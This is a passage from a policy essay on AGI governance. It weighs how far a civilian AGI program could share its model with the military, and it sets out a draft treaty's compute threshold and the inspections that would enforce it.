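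Congress could give the military some access to the civilian model, which would reduce its reason to build its own. The Space Act's rule about sharing discoveries is a precedent, but sharing an AGI's weights would give the military almost everything the program had made. The civilian agency could instead run the model itself and answer requests from the armed forces under published rules. This might satisfy a logistics office, but probably not a cyber command that wanted to train the model on its own secret attack tools.

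Of these designs, Forethought's draft treaty deals with the objection most directly. Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations without the project's approval, and the text has no exception for armed forces. A member training a model above that threshold would also have to accept oversight to verify that it was not giving the model the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. To enforce these rules, inspectors would need access to military data centers, which governments have strong reasons to refuse.
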